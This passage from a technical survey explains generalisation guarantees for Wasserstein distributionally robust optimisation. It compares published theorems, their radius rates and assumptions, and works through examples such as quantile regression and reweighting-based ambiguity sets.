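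These constants are conservative, and $\tau$ is often unknown. Gao notes that practitioners often choose the radius by cross-validation, testing several values on data held back from training.

### An and Gao's two theorems

An and Gao extend this theory to losses with kinks and to all orders from 1 to 2. Besides the common Lipschitz constant, they assume that gradients change smoothly between kinks, that $P$ satisfies $T_p(\tau)$ and that the models depend smoothly on their parameters.

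Their Theorem 1 covers orders above 1 and up to 2. Given their earlier condition that $\|s\|_{p^*}$ stays above some positive number, here under the true distribution, every model satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\;\le\;R_p(\varepsilon_n;P_n)+C\varepsilon_n^{\,p}+K_n+O\Big(\frac1n\Big),\qquad \varepsilon_n=c_n\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,\big(\ln(1+N)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n}} .$$

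The factor $c_n$ compensates for the chance that slopes are smaller on the sample than under the true distribution. It approaches 1 as the sample grows if the class of slopes is not too complex. The term $K_n$ accounts for data near kinks and is often of order $1/n$. This form of the bound assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz between kinks. The main error then scales as $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, for Wasserstein order 2, but only as $n^{-3/4}$ for order 1.5.

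Theorem 2 covers order 1, where the penalty depends on the Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\,\ell\;\le\;R_1(\varepsilon_n;P_n)+E_n+O\Big(\frac1n\Big),\qquad \varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\tau\ln(N/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $E_n$ bounds how far $R_1$ falls below the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon_nL_f$, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's loss. As described earlier, $E_n$ is of order $n^{-2/3}$ or $1/n$, depending on how many data points have a global slope close to $L_f$.

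Both theorems have versions for attackers who can't split data points, with slightly different error terms. An and Gao also allow dependent data at order 1, and the radius still shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when the data are consecutive states of a suitable Markov chain. In principal component analysis, which finds the $k$ directions along which $d$-dimensional data vary most, $\ln N$ is at most $kd\ln(1+2n)$. An earlier bound for the same problem grew exponentially with $d$.

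They prove no such theorem for infinite order. Their only generalisation bound for that case is for a fixed radius, and it includes the ordinary generalisation error as a separate term that the penalty does not account for.

### Paying for sampling error out of the budget

The remaining error terms are small, but because of them the robust risk alone is not quite an upper bound. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes them at order 2. It uses the dual formula, in which an attacker moves $z$ to maximise the loss minus a transport penalty weighted by $\lambda$, and $\varphi_\lambda(z)$ is the maximum.

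Suppose that the best price for the sample is at least $\underline\lambda>0$, and let

$$\alpha_n=\max\Big\{0,\ \sup_{\lambda\ge\underline\lambda}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\varphi_\lambda-\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_\lambda}{\lambda}\Big\}.$$

Then for every such price,

$$\lambda\varepsilon^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\varphi_\lambda\;\ge\;\lambda(\varepsilon^2-\alpha_n)+\mathbb{E}_P\varphi_\lambda .$$

Minimising both sides shows that the robust risk on the sample is at least the robust risk under the true distribution with the smaller budget $\varepsilon^2-\alpha_n$. The sampling error reduces the budget instead of appearing as a separate term. If $\varepsilon^2>\alpha_n$, the robust risk on the sample is therefore an upper bound on the ordinary risk under the true distribution.

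Most of the proof shows that the price cannot be too low. For small radii it is about $\|s\|_2/(2\varepsilon)$, so Azizian and colleagues require the mean squared slope to stay above a positive number for all models. They then obtain $\alpha_n=\varepsilon\,\varepsilon_n$ with $\varepsilon_n$ of order $n^{-1/2}$. With high probability, every model satisfies

$$R_2\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_n)};P\big)\;\le\;R_2(\varepsilon;P_n)\;\le\;R_2\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_n)};P\big).$$

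If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_n=0.02$, the robust risk on the sample lies between the true robust risks at radii 0.089 and 0.110. The guarantee therefore also covers new data from a somewhat different distribution.

The theorem requires data in the interior of a compact convex set and twice-differentiable losses, so it covers networks with smooth activation functions but not ReLU networks. It also requires the radius to stay below a limit related to the point at which an attacker could raise some model's loss to its maximum everywhere. But a larger radius never lowers the robust risk, so this limit doesn't affect the bound on ordinary risk.

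*Universal Generalization Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Le and Malick, 2024) applies the same argument to any continuous loss on a compact space, including losses of ReLU networks. It allows any continuous transport cost, and in classification the cost of changing a label can be finite. The proof replaces the condition on slopes with a weaker one, that no loss in the class is at its maximum on all the data.

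The gain in generality has a price that their notation hides. They require a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$, the same as in the theorem of Azizian and colleagues, but their radius limits the average cost of movement. If the cost is the $p$-th power of distance, the Wasserstein radius is the $p$-th root of theirs and must be of order

$$n^{-1/(2p)} .$$

At order 2 the rate is $n^{-1/4}$. The two-cluster classifier shows that no proof can improve it under such weak conditions, since replacing the classifier's jump with a steep continuous rise makes little difference.

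| Guarantee | Orders | Losses | True distribution | Radius | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | Any | Light tails | $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ | None |
| Gao | 1 and 2 | Lipschitz at order 1, smooth at order 2 | $T_1$ or $T_2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | About $1/n$ |
| An and Gao | 1 to 2 | Lipschitz, smooth between kinks | $T_p$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ or $1/n$ at order 1, about $n^{-p/2}$ above |
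| Azizian and colleagues | 2 | Smooth, with slopes bounded away from zero on average | Compact convex domain | $n^{-1/2}$ | None |
| Le and Malick | Every finite order | Continuous | Compact domain | $n^{-1/(2p)}$ | None |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which depend on the complexity of the models. In Le and Malick's theorem, these also depend on a lower bound for the Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint. Le and Malick prove that this bound exists but do not calculate it. To illustrate the guarantee, they simulated 500 logistic regression problems, each with 100 data points and five input variables. The robust risk exceeded the true risk in more of these problems as the radius grew.

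### Linear models at every order

If the loss of a linear model depends on a data point $z$ only through $\theta^\top z$, a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the sample acts like a one-dimensional ball of radius $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ around the sample values of $\theta^\top z$. Coverage then only requires this one-dimensional ball to contain the true distribution of $\theta^\top z$ for each $\theta$, so the radius need not scale as $n^{-1/d}$. Wu, Li and Mao (2025) develop this idea in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* for general orders and for risk measures other than the expected loss.

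Their 2022 preprint states a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ for every Wasserstein order $p$. Projection removes the effect of dimension, but not the effect of gaps in the distribution. The two clusters lie on a line, and covering them still takes a radius of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$, so a lemma in the preprint can't hold as printed for $p > 1$.

For some losses the order really doesn't matter. *Quantile regression* predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome, such as the value that it stays below 90% of the time. For the quantile level $\alpha$, the loss has slope $\alpha$ when the outcome is above the prediction and $1-\alpha$ when it is below. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, prove that after the learner optimises the intercept, the order-$p$ penalty is exactly $c_{\alpha,p}\,\varepsilon\,\|(\beta,-1)\|_*$. Here $\beta$ contains the weights,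 the entry −1 appears because outcomes can move too, and for orders above 1

$$c_{\alpha,p}=\Big((1-\alpha)\,\alpha^{p^*}+\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^{p^*}\Big)^{1/p^*}.$$

The constant is the $p^*$-th power mean of the two slopes when a share $1-\alpha$ of the outcomes lies above the prediction. At order 1, it is the larger slope. For the 90% quantile, the constant is 0.9 at order 1, 0.3 at order 2 and 0.18 at infinite order. For the median, it is 0.5 at all three orders.

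For the 90% quantile, a learner can therefore obtain the same penalty at infinite order as at order 1 by making the radius five times as large, whatever the sample size. Zhang, Mao and Wang prove guarantees of order $n^{-1/2}$ that do not depend on the Wasserstein order and require only finite moments, a weaker condition than light tails.

### Reweighting instead of moving

Another way to handle the two clusters is to let the attacker reweight the data points. The true distribution gives each cluster a weight of 0.5, while the sample gives them 0.45 and 0.55, and the relative entropy of the true distribution from the sample is 0.005. A combined ball of that radius therefore contains the true distribution without moving any points, even if the attacker can never move a point beyond a small fixed distance. The typical relative entropy here is $1/(2n)$, so the radius can shrink quickly as the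 sample size $n$ grows.

Birrell and Shen's fixed-radius guarantees also cover such combined attacks, but the guarantees include an error that does not vanish as the radius shrinks. This error is harmless when the penalty is fixed, but it can be as large as a penalty of order $n^{-1/2}$. Their results therefore do not show that the penalty alone covers the sampling error.

### When the average slope is enough

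The absolute-error example suggests when adversarial training can provide a guarantee with a shrinking radius. Suppose that every available loss has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and average slope at least $a>0$ on the sample, and that $P$ satisfies $T_1(\tau)$. By the order-1 argument, the penalty must reach about $L\sqrt{\tau\ln(N/\delta)/n}$. For smooth losses the adversarial penalty is at least $a\varepsilon$, up to a term of order $\varepsilon^2$. An adversarial radius of

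$$\varepsilon=\frac La\sqrt{\frac{\tau\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

is therefore enough, up to errors of order $1/n$ and logarithmic factors. The truth may even consist of separate clusters.

The ratio $L/a$ determines whether this is practical. In the earlier example of a loss with slope 10 at 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, the average slope is 0.1, so the ratio is at least 100. The larger radius also raises the penalty on models with evenly spread slopes, for which the increase may be unnecessary.

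Order 2 can avoid this factor. If $P$ satisfies $T_2(\tau)$, the variance of any smooth loss is at most $\tau/2$ times its mean squared slope (the Poincaré inequality). The root mean square slope therefore bounds the typical sampling error with the same constant for every model, which the average slope does not do. Suppose inputs are normally distributed and a loss is zero except for a spike of fixed height and width. If the spike moves from a region with 1% of the probability to one with 0.01%, the typical sampling error and the root mean square slope both fall by a factor of about 10. The average slope falls by a factor of about 100, so the adversarial radius would have to be about ten times as large for the penalty to cover the sampling error.

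By contrast, the order-2 ball has little advantage in linear regression with normal residuals, because a 25% larger adversarial radius gives the same leading penalty as the order-2 ball for every choice of weights.

Neither order helps if the sample misses the spike, because the loss then has zero slope at every sample point. A sample of 10,000 points misses a region with 0.01% of the probability about 37% of the time. An order-1 attacker can still move a little probability to the top of the spike, however far away it is. Order 1 is therefore the safest choice when models may have high losses where the sample has no data, but it also penalises spikes where no data will ever appear.
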